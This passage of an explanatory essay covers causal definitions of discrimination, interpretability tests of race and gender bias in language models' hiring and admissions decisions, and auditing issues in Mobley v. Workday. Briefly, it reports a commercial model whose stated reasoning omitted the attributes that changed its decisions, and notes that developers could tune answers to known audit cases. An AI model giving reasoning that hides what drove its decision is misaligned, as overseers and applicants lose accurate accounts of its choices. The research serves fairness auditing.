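The second alignment may pass only because it ignores the mixed résumés. Suppose it instead counts both mixed résumés as Black, because most people with either one are Black. A Black applicant's callback rate is then 12% or 8%, depending on the résumé. The best prediction a high-level model can make for Black applicants is 10%, which is always off by two percentage points. This is acceptable if ε is slightly more than 0.02. But a model that predicts 10% for everyone, Black or white, is also never off by more than two points, so this tolerance, though it looks strict, is too loose to distinguish a model in which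 race lowers the callback rate from one in which race has no effect.

The analyst also has to combine the effects of the different low-level changes into one number. Starting from Greg at Harvard, the three ways of becoming Black lower the callback rate by 0, 4 and 4 points, an average of 2.7. Mossé and colleagues point out that averaging is already a moral choice. They cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued in 1989 that to understand sex discrimination, the law should look at the experience of the most marginalised women, particularly Black women. They suggest the maximum or the geometric mean as alternatives. The maximum here is 4, which fits Crenshaw's concern. The geometric mean is 0, because a single zero makes the product zero, so it would hide the harm completely. Even without zeros, the geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average, which makes it an odd choice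 for this purpose.

It is an open question whether the effects of race are regular enough for any such summary. The philosopher Alex Tolbert, whom Mossé and colleagues cite, doubts that they are similar enough for racial categories to explain much. If Tolbert is right, an alignment that worked for callbacks in one industry might fail in another.

### Which comparisons matter

A consistent alignment doesn't guarantee that an experiment makes a relevant comparison. Changing "Andrew" to "Anne" on an engineer's résumé may move the applicant from a large, ordinary group of men to a small, unusual group of women. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such counterfactuals strange, and Mossé and colleagues agree that this can be a reason to reject a particular experiment. But the unusual group may be the one that matters. If we think women who study engineering should have the same opportunities as men who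 do, we want to know how employers treat them, however few there are. Equal treatment of the engineers, though, wouldn't show that the employer treats other women fairly.

The same reasoning applies to what an experimenter holds fixed. Kohler-Hausmann describes a faulty test in which a man and a woman attend a job interview in the same dress. In a single causal model, holding the dress fixed implies that clothing is separate from gender, which is absurd when the experiment is run because people expect men and women to dress differently. With two levels, a researcher can count clothing as part of gender and still hold it fixed, to compare how an employer treats women and men in dresses. Whether that is the right comparison depends on what the researcher wants to know. The framework's clearest practical advantage seems to be that it separates the question of what gender consists of from the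 question of which people deserve equal treatment.

It also gives a more precise account of the disagreement in *Bostock*. One can model gender with two values, man and woman, and keep sexual orientation out of it, as the dissent does. Or one can use four values that also record whether someone conforms to the norms for their gender. An employee's attraction to men then makes him a gender-nonconforming man, so changing his orientation is a way of changing his gender in this broader sense. The employer wouldn't have fired a conforming man, and gender in this sense made a difference. (The majority reached the same verdict by a different route, since it changed only whether the employee was a man or a woman.)

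If the employer treats conforming and nonconforming men very differently, causal consistency supports using the four values, because a single value for "man" would combine the two groups. But consistency can't be the whole justification, because it would also support adding earlobes to the model if the employer hated attached earlobes. It supports categories that match the decision-maker's habits, and which of those categories to protect is a legal question.

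Critics of the causal definition can instead take the "because" in "because of sex" to be constitutive in such cases, as when we say that someone is Catholic because of what they believe. Firing a man for being attracted to men could then count as sex discrimination because he broke a norm about how men should behave, regardless of what would have happened to a woman. In the 2025 version, Mossé and colleagues discuss constitutive explanation separately and distinguish discrimination based on an attribute from discrimination based on norms. The two readings can lead to different conclusions. An employer who enforced one norm against men and a matching norm against women might treat both equally badly, so a test that only swapped their sex would detect no discrimination.

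The framework answers the modularity argument as stated, because the conclusion follows only if race and its constituents have to be in the same model. It helps less with the larger changes Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have in mind. An alignment is a fixed rule for translating features into race or gender. Changing one applicant's name from Jamal to Greg doesn't change that rule, because the names still mean the same things to employers. But if men and women applied to mathematics departments in equal numbers, the choice of department would no longer have the same relation to gender. The rule would have to change, and the definition of causal consistency doesn't determine how. The framework is therefore much better suited to asking how an employer treated a particular application than how people would fare in a society with different racial or gender categories.

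On the narrower question, the two camps are closer than they sound. Kohler-Hausmann requires an account of what constitutes race and a moral theory before anyone calls an action discriminatory, and Mossé and colleagues need an alignment and a choice of relevant comparisons before they can calculate an effect. They still disagree about whether the calculation adds anything, but it does at least show when the moral disagreement affects the verdict. For the employer in the table, the verdict depends on whether attending Howard is part of being Black. If another employer called back Greg more often than Jamal and treated the two universities alike, the calculation would show an effect of race under either alignment, and the argument about Howard wouldn't change the verdict.

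## What have tests found about race and gender in language models' decisions?

Researchers usually test language models for discrimination by changing the name on an application, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with employers. What a name stands for is as debatable in these tests as in tests of employers, but researchers can also look inside a language model for the activations through which the name affects the answer. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) used DAS to do this in two small models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B.

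### Admissions and hiring with invented applicants

In the admissions task, the model reads a short profile of an applicant to one of 20 American universities. The profile gives the applicant's grade average and how many campus clubs and strong recommendation letters they have. The hiring task covers 40 jobs and gives years of experience, highest degree and number of referrals. Nguyen and Tan drew these values at random. The profile never mentions race, but each applicant has a name from one of four lists of 100 names: Asian, Black, Latino or White. The model answers "Yes" or "No".

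Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 49.75% of those with Black names, a gap of about 12 percentage points. Llama hired 83% of applicants with Asian names and 50% of those with White names, a gap of about 33 points. The paper's abstract reports these gaps as relative differences of 26% and 60%, while the rates above give 25% and 66%. The figures probably differ because they come from different samples of profiles. The team looked for prompts on which the models treated the groups differently, so the gaps don't show how common such bias is.

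To measure bias, Nguyen and Tan give the same qualifications to an applicant from each group and take the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0. They average this over N sets of qualifications:

bias score = (100/N) × Σ SD(decisions for the four applicants)

A set of qualifications contributes 0 if all four applicants get the same answer, 43 if one gets a different answer from the other three, and 50 if two get each answer. Gemma's score in admissions was 13.54, so the decision depended on the name for 27% to 31% of the sets of qualifications.

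Adding an instruction not to discriminate raised Gemma's bias score to 19.60 in admissions, and from 8.55 to 20.34 in hiring. Some other wordings lowered the score to 0, but only because Gemma then rejected everyone. Llama usually accepted nearly everyone when given such instructions. A low bias score therefore means little unless the acceptance rate also stays reasonable.

### The network's own answer as the target

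Nguyen and Tan used the language model itself as the high-level model that DAS requires, to avoid inventing a rule for how grades and letters combine with race. In one of their examples, the base is Gustavo, who has a 3.69 grade average and three strong letters, and the model rejects him. If his name is changed to Mei, the model accepts the same profile, so the target is "Yes". The source is a different applicant called Mei, with a 1.73 average and no letters. Copying her weak record as well would probably leave the rejection in place, so the swap has to carry over the effect of her name without her record.

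IIA here is the share of swaps in which editing the activations gives the same answer as editing the name. Gemma's best IIA was 85% in admissions (layer 10) and 84% in hiring (layer 12), both at the last position of the prompt. IIA reached only 66% at the end of the name, perhaps because names of different lengths put the same information in different positions. Llama's best IIA was 72%, although an appendix gives 74%.

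The team balanced the test pairs between the possible changes of answer, so a swap that changes nothing should score about 50%. In Gemma's admissions task, the learned subspace did better than a random one at all 20 universities, and better than copying the whole vector. The hiring results were less consistent. Random swaps scored higher for a few jobs where the name made little difference, because leaving the answer unchanged is usually right in those cases.

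The subspaces are large, spanning 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of Llama's 3,072. The team chose these sizes because they worked best for reducing bias.

Using the network as its own high-level model makes the test easier to pass, because the only hypothesis is that the name acts through the chosen subspace. A rule such as "approve when a − b plus the postcode is at least 1" can itself be wrong. Suppose an auditor tests the toy lending network this way, using the postcode as a cue to group. Copying h2 always gives the same decision as changing the postcode in the input, so IIA is 100%. The auditor might then call h2 the "group subspace", even though changing g has no effect.

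Gemma's subspace could also carry something other than race. The names differ in gender, and perhaps in the age or social class they suggest. By layer 10, the model may have already reduced the name to a tendency to answer "Yes" or "No", which would be enough to pass the swaps because the target is only a yes or a no. Copying the subspace into a different question, such as which group the applicant belongs to, could help distinguish these possibilities.

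### Averaging the subspace and removing it

If a subspace carries everything a name contributes to the decision, giving every applicant the same value in that subspace should make the name irrelevant. Zur (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Interpretable, Debiased, and Accessible Language Models*, had tried this for gender, also with the network's own output as the target. The network, a version of BERT that scored the emotion in a sentence, gave different scores to the two sentences in pairs such as "he feels happy" and "she feels happy". Replacing the gender subspace with the average of its male and female values reduced the mean difference from 3.82 to 1.10, but also reduced the correlation with human ratings from 0.69 to 0.65.

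Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's value in the race subspace with the average over all four groups. The table gives acceptance rates in percent, before and after:

| Model and task | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 58 → 60 | 50 → 63 | 52 → 62 | 62 → 58 | 13.54 → 5.75 |
| Gemma, hiring | 64 → 66 | 62 → 68 | 62 → 67 | 70 → 66 | 8.55 → 5.31 |
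| Llama, admissions | 56 → 50 | 51 → 53 | 52 → 55 | 51 → 56 | 14.20 → 9.58 |
| Llama, hiring | 83 → 20 | 66 → 69 | 79 → 55 | 50 → 85 | 26.79 → 37.84 |

Gemma's bias score fell by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring. But in admissions the order of the groups reversed, with Black applicants accepted most often and White applicants least often. In hiring, the groups were within two points of each other, but a score of 5.31 means the decision still depended on the name for 11% to 12% of profiles. Llama's hiring decisions became more biased, in the opposite direction.

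So some of the name's effect must reach the answer from outside the subspace, and the reversals suggest that this part can oppose the part inside it. Later layers may also handle the averaged value badly because few real applicants produce it.

The team also tried removing the subspace. In admissions, this cut Gemma's score to 2.60 and raised the acceptance rate by about eight points. In hiring, Gemma rejected everyone. Removing a random subspace of the same size made it reject everyone in both tasks, so the hiring result shows only that removing that many dimensions disrupts the model's decisions.

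### Realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used larger models and a gentler edit. They gave the models real résumés from the IT sector, with names that signalled race and gender, and included an instruction against bias in every prompt. With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added details such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

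The same happened in commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. For 63 résumés, changing the race or gender signal changed Claude's decision, but its written reasoning never mentioned either attribute.

The edit, which the researchers could make only in the open models, has three steps:

1. Average the activations for prompts that signal each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1.
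2. Find the point b halfway between the two groups along u.
3. Move every activation vector v to that point, in every layer and at every position in the text: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If White-associated prompts average 3 along the direction and Black-associated prompts average 1, every applicant's value is set to 2. Removing the direction would set every value to 0, which is outside the range between the two averages. In early trials, removing it left Google's Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

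In four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than one. Scores on a broad exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit worked on résumés even though the researchers had derived the directions from different texts, a separate set of artificial decisions. It also reduced the gap when they removed the names and signalled race through membership of a college alumni group, such as Howard's or Georgetown's.

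These results show a reduction in bias much more convincingly than those for Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. But Karvonen and Marks tested the effect of editing a direction, without a causal model that predicts what each swap should do. The gap would close if the models were using race along that direction, but it could also close if the edit disturbed something else the bias depends on.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared 29 models across 177 occupations, stating each candidate's race, gender and disability explicitly. Models trained to follow instructions selected female candidates 13% more often than equally qualified male ones. They also selected Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, whereas Gemma 2B favoured White names. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. A comparison of ten pairs of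 models before and after this training found that it made the advantages about five times as large.

Wang and colleagues also found that, in the deeper layers of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the later training had shifted the contributions of race and gender towards hiring Black and female candidates. The contribution of disability ended up slightly negative. This analysis describes how training changed the model's representations, but it doesn't test a causal model of its decisions. Still, the behavioural results make it unwise to generalise from the two small models about which groups language models favour.

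### Recognising a group without stereotyping it

A model that translates a text or searches for people may need to recognise which group a name is associated with. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether one can remove stereotypes and keep this ability. They had Gemma 2 9B assign a race to each name on a list, which it did with 94.9% accuracy, and then assign a race to professions such as engineer and janitor, which has no right answer. Their measure of bias compares the model's choices with an even split:

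KL = Σ P(c) × log( P(c) / R(c) )

P(c) is the share of answers that name group c, and R(c) is 1/4 for each of the four groups. The result is zero if the model names all groups equally often, and it grows as the answers become more uneven.

When Shan and Mueller set to zero the 100 sparse autoencoder features in each layer that contributed most to assigning races to names, bias about professions fell by 34.2%, while accuracy on names fell by only 2.1%. The same method reduced gender bias by 6.1% with no loss of accuracy. But it increased bias about which professions need which education by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything.

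Removing the features that matter most for a task hardly affected it, which is odd. Shan and Mueller found that many of these features respond to formal or technical language instead of mentions of race. The effects also varied by profession, with less racial stereotyping of engineers and more of janitors. The paper describes stereotyping as independent of recognition in one place and race bias as deeply entangled with recognition in another. The results fit a partial separation. Like the edit to hiring models, this experiment measures what happens when features are removed, so it doesn't establish how the model combines a profession with a race.

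### Internal differences that the answers don't show

Removing features can reveal a bias only if the bias appears in the output. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias at an earlier stage, in how Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B represent a user's expertise. They averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", subtracted the average for sentences by novices, and measured how far other prompts lay along the resulting direction.

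The team then asked the models work-related questions from 20 professions, adding a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman". The phrase changed the internal score even where it had little effect on the answer's complexity. For example, the smaller Gemma model's scores were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. Stating a relevant profession often reduced these differences. However, the paper is inconsistent about how strong the differences are. According to one caption, differences by race and gender are not significant, but it is unclear whether this includes the internal scores.

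Pushing activations along the same direction, towards lower expertise, reduced the hiring rate from 49.6% to 24.8% in the smaller Gemma model, from 78.4% to 52.7% in the larger one and from 95.3% to 41.2% in Llama. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that hidden differences between groups could affect hiring even when the decisions look equal. But they report in the appendix that groups did not differ significantly in the hiring task, either in hiring rates or in the internal scores, so the evidence for a hidden bias comes from the question task.

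They propose a causal model in which a user's group affects the representation of expertise, and that representation affects the output. But they test the two links separately, and both could hold even if the model doesn't use the representation in ordinary decisions. In Llama, steering towards expertise made the model hire more people, but rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. So a direction that can control the output may contribute little to it when nobody intervenes, as with the spurious directions found by DAS. A better test would swap only the expertise value between two users from different groups and check whether the answer changes as the causal model predicts.

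Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found an even larger gap between what a model represents and what it uses. The task was to predict how people from different groups answer opinion surveys. In Mistral 7B, the distances between groups inside a single attention head correlated with the real differences in their answers, at up to about 0.6 but only 0.2 to 0.3 for combinations of race and religion. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. Copying activations between identities had its clearest effect for one of the combinations that the head represented least faithfully. These experiments also measure the effect of activations without a high-level model, and they concern imitating groups rather than making decisions about them.

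### Do these models have a general representation of race?

If a model used one representation of race everywhere, a subspace learned in one setting should also work in others. Nguyen and Tan tested this by averaging Gemma's race subspace in settings where they had not trained it. The brackets show the change in the acceptance rate in percentage points:

| Subspace learned on → applied to | Original bias score | Race subspace averaged | Whole layer averaged |
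|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions → hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4) | 20.67 (−38) |
| Paragraph → bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37) | 15.19 (−8) |
| Race implied by name → stated | 22.32 | 4.83 (+21) | 5.05 (+16) |
| Hiring → admissions | 11.91 | 8.32 (+0) | 10.87 (+1) |
| Bulleted list → paragraph | 10.94 | 6.44 (+2) | 7.31 (+5) |
| Race stated → implied by name | 12.04 | 4.41 (+12) | 20.71 (−37) |

The transfer from admissions to hiring cut the score, but removing a random subspace in the same layer also cut it, to 3.95, so the transfer may be less successful than it looks. When the team presented the same profiles as a bulleted list, averaging made Gemma reject almost everyone. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the race subspace worked barely better than averaging the whole layer. The reverse transfers went somewhat better. In Llama, no transfer usefully reduced bias.

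Swaps transferred even less well. Swapping a subspace learned on hiring gave close to chance IIA in admissions, although averaging the same subspace had reduced bias there. This makes sense because averaging only has to disturb the name's effect, while a swap has to replace one applicant's value with another's and produce the right decision.

Stating race also changed which applicants Gemma favoured. It accepted applicants with White names most often, but when the prompt stated applicants' race, it accepted only 19% of White applicants, compared with 57% to 71% of the other groups. A single race variable with a fixed effect on admissions can't explain both patterns.

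Two studies of medical text also found that race is difficult to locate. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, had OLMo 7B describe invented patients. When the patients had sarcoidosis, the model made 98% of them female. Copying the activations for "Male" into one middle layer made every patient male, but the researchers had to make those activations at least twice as large, so this wasn't an ordinary interchange intervention. Changing race in the same way had less effect, and worked better when the researchers edited several neighbouring layers together. Race therefore seems to be more spread out than gender in this model. The experiment tests whether activations can change the patient's description, but it doesn't use a causal model of how the network chooses that description.

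*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) compared explicit mentions of race in clinical notes with indirect cues such as a patient's language or country. In Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two kinds of cue involved sets of neurons that only partly overlapped. When the models had to guess a patient's race from indirect cues alone, Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Reversing and amplifying the neurons linked to explicit racial terms corrected about 80% of these errors. The other two models made far fewer errors of their most common type, and the same change corrected all 27 of Qwen's and 12 of Mistral's 16. Changing the neurons linked to indirect cues had less effect.

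Hu and colleagues looked for neurons only in the last four layers and kept those that promote words such as "Asian". Reversing these neurons may only stop the model from writing such words. The experiment tests how the chosen neurons affect a label, but it doesn't test a causal model or a decision about treatment.

Karvonen and Marks provide the strongest evidence for something more general. Their directions carried over from artificial decisions to real résumés and from names to colleges. They used larger models, considered only Black and White candidates, and edited every layer and position, so they didn't need to locate the information for each prompt. They also only neutralised race, which is easier than swapping it. No study has varied these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear which explains the better transfer.

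If a subspace learned from names represents race in general, it should also produce the right swaps when the text states the applicant's race, or when the decision is about a job instead of a university place. Nguyen and Tan's subspaces failed this test, though the study covered only linear subspaces of two small models. They did find that in Gemma, when the prompt is written as a paragraph, much of a name's effect on admissions passes through a particular part of layer 10. An auditor who changed the paragraph to a list would have to search for the subspace again.

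## What can the method show about a decision system in use?

Nguyen and Tan had the weights of the models they studied, wrote the applications themselves and treated the model's "Yes" or "No" as the decision. An auditor of a system that employers or banks use may have none of these advantages. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in the federal court in San Francisco, has raised many of the problems such an auditor would face. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and was rejected every time, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026). The court hasn't decided whether the tools discriminate. The first problem for an auditor is what counts as the decision.

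### Which decision, and who makes it?

One of the disputed tools compares the skills in a job posting with those in a CV and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. The employer decides how to use that rating. Suppose a different name would lower an applicant's match from "good" to "fair". That would rule the applicant out if the employer hides everyone below "good", but it may make little difference if a recruiter reads every CV.

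Workday relies on this difference between label and decision. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings of 10 November 2026, which are one party's arguments, not findings. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject.

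*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains when the court thinks a software maker can be responsible for an employer's screening. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't responsible, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The court let the applicants sue Workday as the employers' agent because they allege that its tools do take part, by rejecting some candidates and recommending others. Applicants can't join the group claim about age if an employer screened them only on criteria it chose itself.

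An auditor could in principle treat the network, the employer's rule and the recruiter as one low-level model, but nobody can copy a recruiter's state of mind from one application to another. The auditor could instead show recruiters the same application with different match labels and count the rejections for each label. Without such an experiment, a swap test on the network supports claims only about the label, not about who got the job.

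Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. But the employers chose whether to enable the features and were filling different jobs, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened to the same application without the tool. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

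### What access does the auditor need?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- **Black-box:** the auditor submits inputs and sees the outputs.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor also gets some internal information, such as certain activations.
- **White-box:** the auditor gets the weights, activations and gradients, and can retrain the system.
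- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor gets information about how the company built and uses the system, such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

To use DAS, an auditor needs the activations and gradients and must be able to overwrite activations during a run, but doesn't need a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues use the term de facto white-box access for an arrangement in which auditors can run any experiment on the system but can't copy its parameters. Trade secrets are therefore not a sufficient reason to rule out internal tests, though a company may still refuse them. When their paper appeared, the publicly known voluntary audits of leading AI systems had mostly been black-box.

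*Mobley* shows that the information an auditor lacks may be outside the network. In May 2026, the court refused to order Workday to hand over its bias test results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the results. The court also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday controls it. Workday says the data the plaintiffs did obtain don't include ages. Even with the complete network, an auditor in this position wouldn't know which applications to test or which group each applicant belonged to.

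Black-box tests are useful because they require few resources and work on any type of model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this much access, and that the results are certain to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This holds for the inputs the auditor tries, if the company runs the same version for everyone else. Casper and colleagues reply that there are far too many possible inputs to try, and that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying problem. The two papers are compatible because the first describes the minimum access an audit needs and the second what a rigorous audit requires.

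### When is changing an input enough?

If race, sex or age is one of the inputs, the auditor can change it, keep the other inputs fixed and compare the decisions. In the toy lending network, flipping the group input, g, shows whether group drives the decision, but a swap test can give a false positive.

The same approach works for a single visible proxy, such as a postcode or the word "women's" on a résumé. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) that the auditor only needs to be able to query the model.

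Changing the inputs and observing the output also works for models that aren't neural networks. In a linear score, the weight on an input shows directly how much the model uses it, and in a small decision tree one can follow the rules by hand. Neither has the layer of activations that distributed alignment search (DAS) needs. The definitions of causal abstraction still apply, because they cover any causal model, but when a lender's model combines hundreds of trees, changing the inputs is usually the practical test.

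Proxies made of several inputs are harder to find. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Neither attendance nor age alone reveals an applicant's sex, but together they can show that the applicant attended before that year and is therefore male. An auditor who suspects this can change both inputs together. In a photograph, though, skin colour corresponds to countless combinations of pixels. A map of the pixels that most affect the output may highlight the face without showing whether the model responds to skin colour or to something else about the face. An input test would need pairs of photographs that differ only in skin colour.

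This is where an internal test can add something, because interchange interventions don't require matched pairs. They require inputs labelled with the attribute, and a high-level model that predicts how the attribute combines with everything else. Suppose a network scores application letters, and an auditor suspects that it infers the writer's sex from whatever cues it finds and then lowers the score for women. The auditor could:

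1. Use DAS to learn a subspace from letters in which the cue is membership of a women's chess club.
2. Copy that subspace into men's letters from letters in which the only cue is maternity leave.
3. Check whether the scores fall as the high-level model predicts.

If the cues share one subspace, and the result holds for further cues that played no part in the search, the network has probably combined them into one variable. If each cue needs its own subspace, the network may be penalising each phrase separately. An input test shows a penalty for both phrases in either case.

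Knowing which of the two mechanisms lowered the score helps to predict how the network will treat an untested cue and to choose a repair. Deleting the word "women's" from every letter does little good if the network can infer the applicant's gender from the rest of the text. The distinction makes no difference to the rejected applicant, though.

If the women in the sample have more career breaks than the men, a search based on gender labels may find a subspace for career breaks instead of gender. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs letters from men with career breaks and women without them, so an internal test still needs carefully chosen inputs.

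### Which effects of race are acceptable?

Before testing, the auditor has to settle what race consists of, which is the modularity problem again, and then which of its effects may influence the decision. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, offer two labels for variables that race or gender influences:

- A **resolving variable** is one whose dependence on the attribute we accept as non-discriminatory. In the Berkeley admissions case, many people put the choice of department in this category.
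- A **proxy** is one that we think should not affect the decision, such as a name.

People have to choose these labels, since the data don't contain them, and decide how to treat variables that have no label. From what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptical viewpoint, every causal path from the attribute to the decision is a problem unless a resolving variable blocks it. From the benevolent viewpoint, a path is a problem only if it passes through a proxy. If race affects income and a lender relies on income, a sceptic considers this discriminatory until someone gives a reason to treat income as resolving. From the benevolent viewpoint, it is acceptable until someone gives a reason to treat income as a proxy.

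The team proves that no statistic calculated from the attributes, features, outcomes and predictions can determine in general whether unresolved discrimination exists, even once the resolving variables are agreed. This is because two different causal structures can produce exactly the same data.

Their definition of proxy discrimination uses an intervention. A decision R doesn't discriminate through a proxy P if, for any two values p and p′,

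P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

This intervention changes the proxy in the applicant's life rather than on the application form, so everything that depends on the proxy changes too. Weerts and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that selects applicants for a software job. The model gives a large weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject, a possible proxy for gender. Changing the subject on the form hardly affects the score. But people who study computer science start programming earlier, so an applicant who had really studied it would have more experience and therefore a higher score.

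In a linear version, let X be years of experience and P be 1 for a computer science degree and 0 otherwise. The score is λ_P × P + λ_X × X, and the degree adds β years of experience. The full effect of the degree on the score is then

λ_P + λ_X × β

Suppose each year of experience adds 2 points and the degree adds half a year. Two models with different weights on the degree give opposite results:

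| Weight on the degree | Effect of changing the form | Effect of really having the degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |

By Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, the first model discriminates through the degree even though it passes the input test, while the second doesn't, even though it fails the test. Their method for removing proxy discrimination would select the second model, which needs the degree as an input to cancel the degree's influence. Leaving the proxy out works only if it doesn't affect any of the other inputs.

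Neither an input test nor an internal swap can reveal β, because β describes what happens in applicants' lives, not how the network processes their applications. An auditor who reports that degree subject has no effect needs to say which of the two changes the claim refers to.

### How leaving out race can create a proxy

Lenders and employers may try to avoid discrimination by removing race from the data. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show how this can go wrong. In their example, a loan clerk sets the interest rate

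y = β₀ − x₁ − z

where β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's relative salary and z encodes race, with positive values for White applicants, who therefore pay less. The clerk ignores the neighbourhood, x₂, but it has a correlation of r with race.

A company now trains a linear model on the clerk's decisions without giving it race. If salary is unrelated to race and neighbourhood, and the variables are on the same scale, the best-fitting model is

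ŷ = β₀ − x₁ − r × x₂

The model uses neighbourhood as a partial substitute for race, which influenced the clerk's decisions. If r is 0.6, two applicants with the same salary pay rates 1.2 points apart when one lives in a neighbourhood one unit above average and the other in a neighbourhood one unit below. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination, because training has changed a feature's influence because of its association with a protected attribute.

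Changing the neighbourhood in the input shows that its weight is 0.6, but not why the model learned that weight. A model trained on another dataset might learn the same weight because neighbourhood predicts repayment in that data. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to compare the model with the decisions it learned from, which requires the training data and the applicants' race.

Searching inside the model wouldn't help either, because it computes the interest rate directly from the neighbourhood, with no intermediate step that estimates race. A neural network could learn to do the same. An auditor who found no race variable would be wrong to conclude that the system was free of proxy discrimination.

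Grabowicz and colleagues propose including race during training and then, when using the model, replacing its effect with the average over the population. The model then gives salary the same weight the clerk did and gives the neighbourhood no weight. In their experiments with artificial data, when they dropped the protected attribute, the influence of a feature correlated with it grew with the correlation. With their method, the feature's influence stayed close to its original level. If earlier discrimination has lowered some applicants' salaries, the company has to correct the salaries separately.

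### What does the law ask?

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. Grabowicz and colleagues express the absence of each as an equation, with x for the other features and z and z′ for two groups:

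- no disparate treatment: P(y | x, z) = P(y | x, z′)
- no disparate impact: P(y | z) = P(y | z′), unless business necessity justifies the difference

In the segregated population, the toy lending network satisfies the first equation but not the second, because it approves 75% of one group and 25% of the other. The alternative network, which uses group instead of postcode, violates both equations but makes the same decisions in this population, so the lender's records can't show whether the first equation holds.

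Even so, the causal result isn't enough to decide either legal question. The lender can defend the gap by arguing that using postcode is a business necessity, which depends on facts about repayment that aren't in the network. And as Weerts and colleagues explain, disparate treatment in the United States generally requires intent or an explicit classification by a protected characteristic. Most scholars have assumed that a lender avoids disparate treatment by leaving such characteristics out of the inputs, unless someone chose the other inputs to disadvantage a group. Good evidence that a network reconstructs race in a hidden layer and uses it in its decisions would make that assumption harder to defend, but a court would still have to decide whether this counts as a classification.

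EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination doesn't require intent, and the decision-maker generally can't justify it. Weerts and colleagues argue that an algorithm can discriminate directly through a proxy if the proxy meets two conditions. It must be inextricably linked to the protected characteristic (which they call proxy capacity), and it must significantly influence someone's worse treatment (proxy use).

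Courts have found such a link between pregnancy and sex. British judges apply a strict version of the test, in which everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. This was direct discrimination because, among people aged 60 to 64, only men had to pay. The EU's Court of Justice has been somewhat more flexible, but it has also held that a person's country of birth doesn't by itself establish their ethnic origin.

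A strong correlation is therefore not enough. In a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, the category "husband" contains 19,715 men and one woman, and Weerts and colleagues consider it almost certainly linked to sex in the required way. All 23 people from Laos are in the category "Asian-Pac-Islander", but they doubt that a court would accept this link. The sample is tiny, and it isn't clear that these people would have come from another country if their race had been different. The same doubt applies to postcode in the toy population, even though it matches group exactly. An internal test can provide evidence that a system uses a proxy, but it can't establish that the proxy is linked to the group in the required way.

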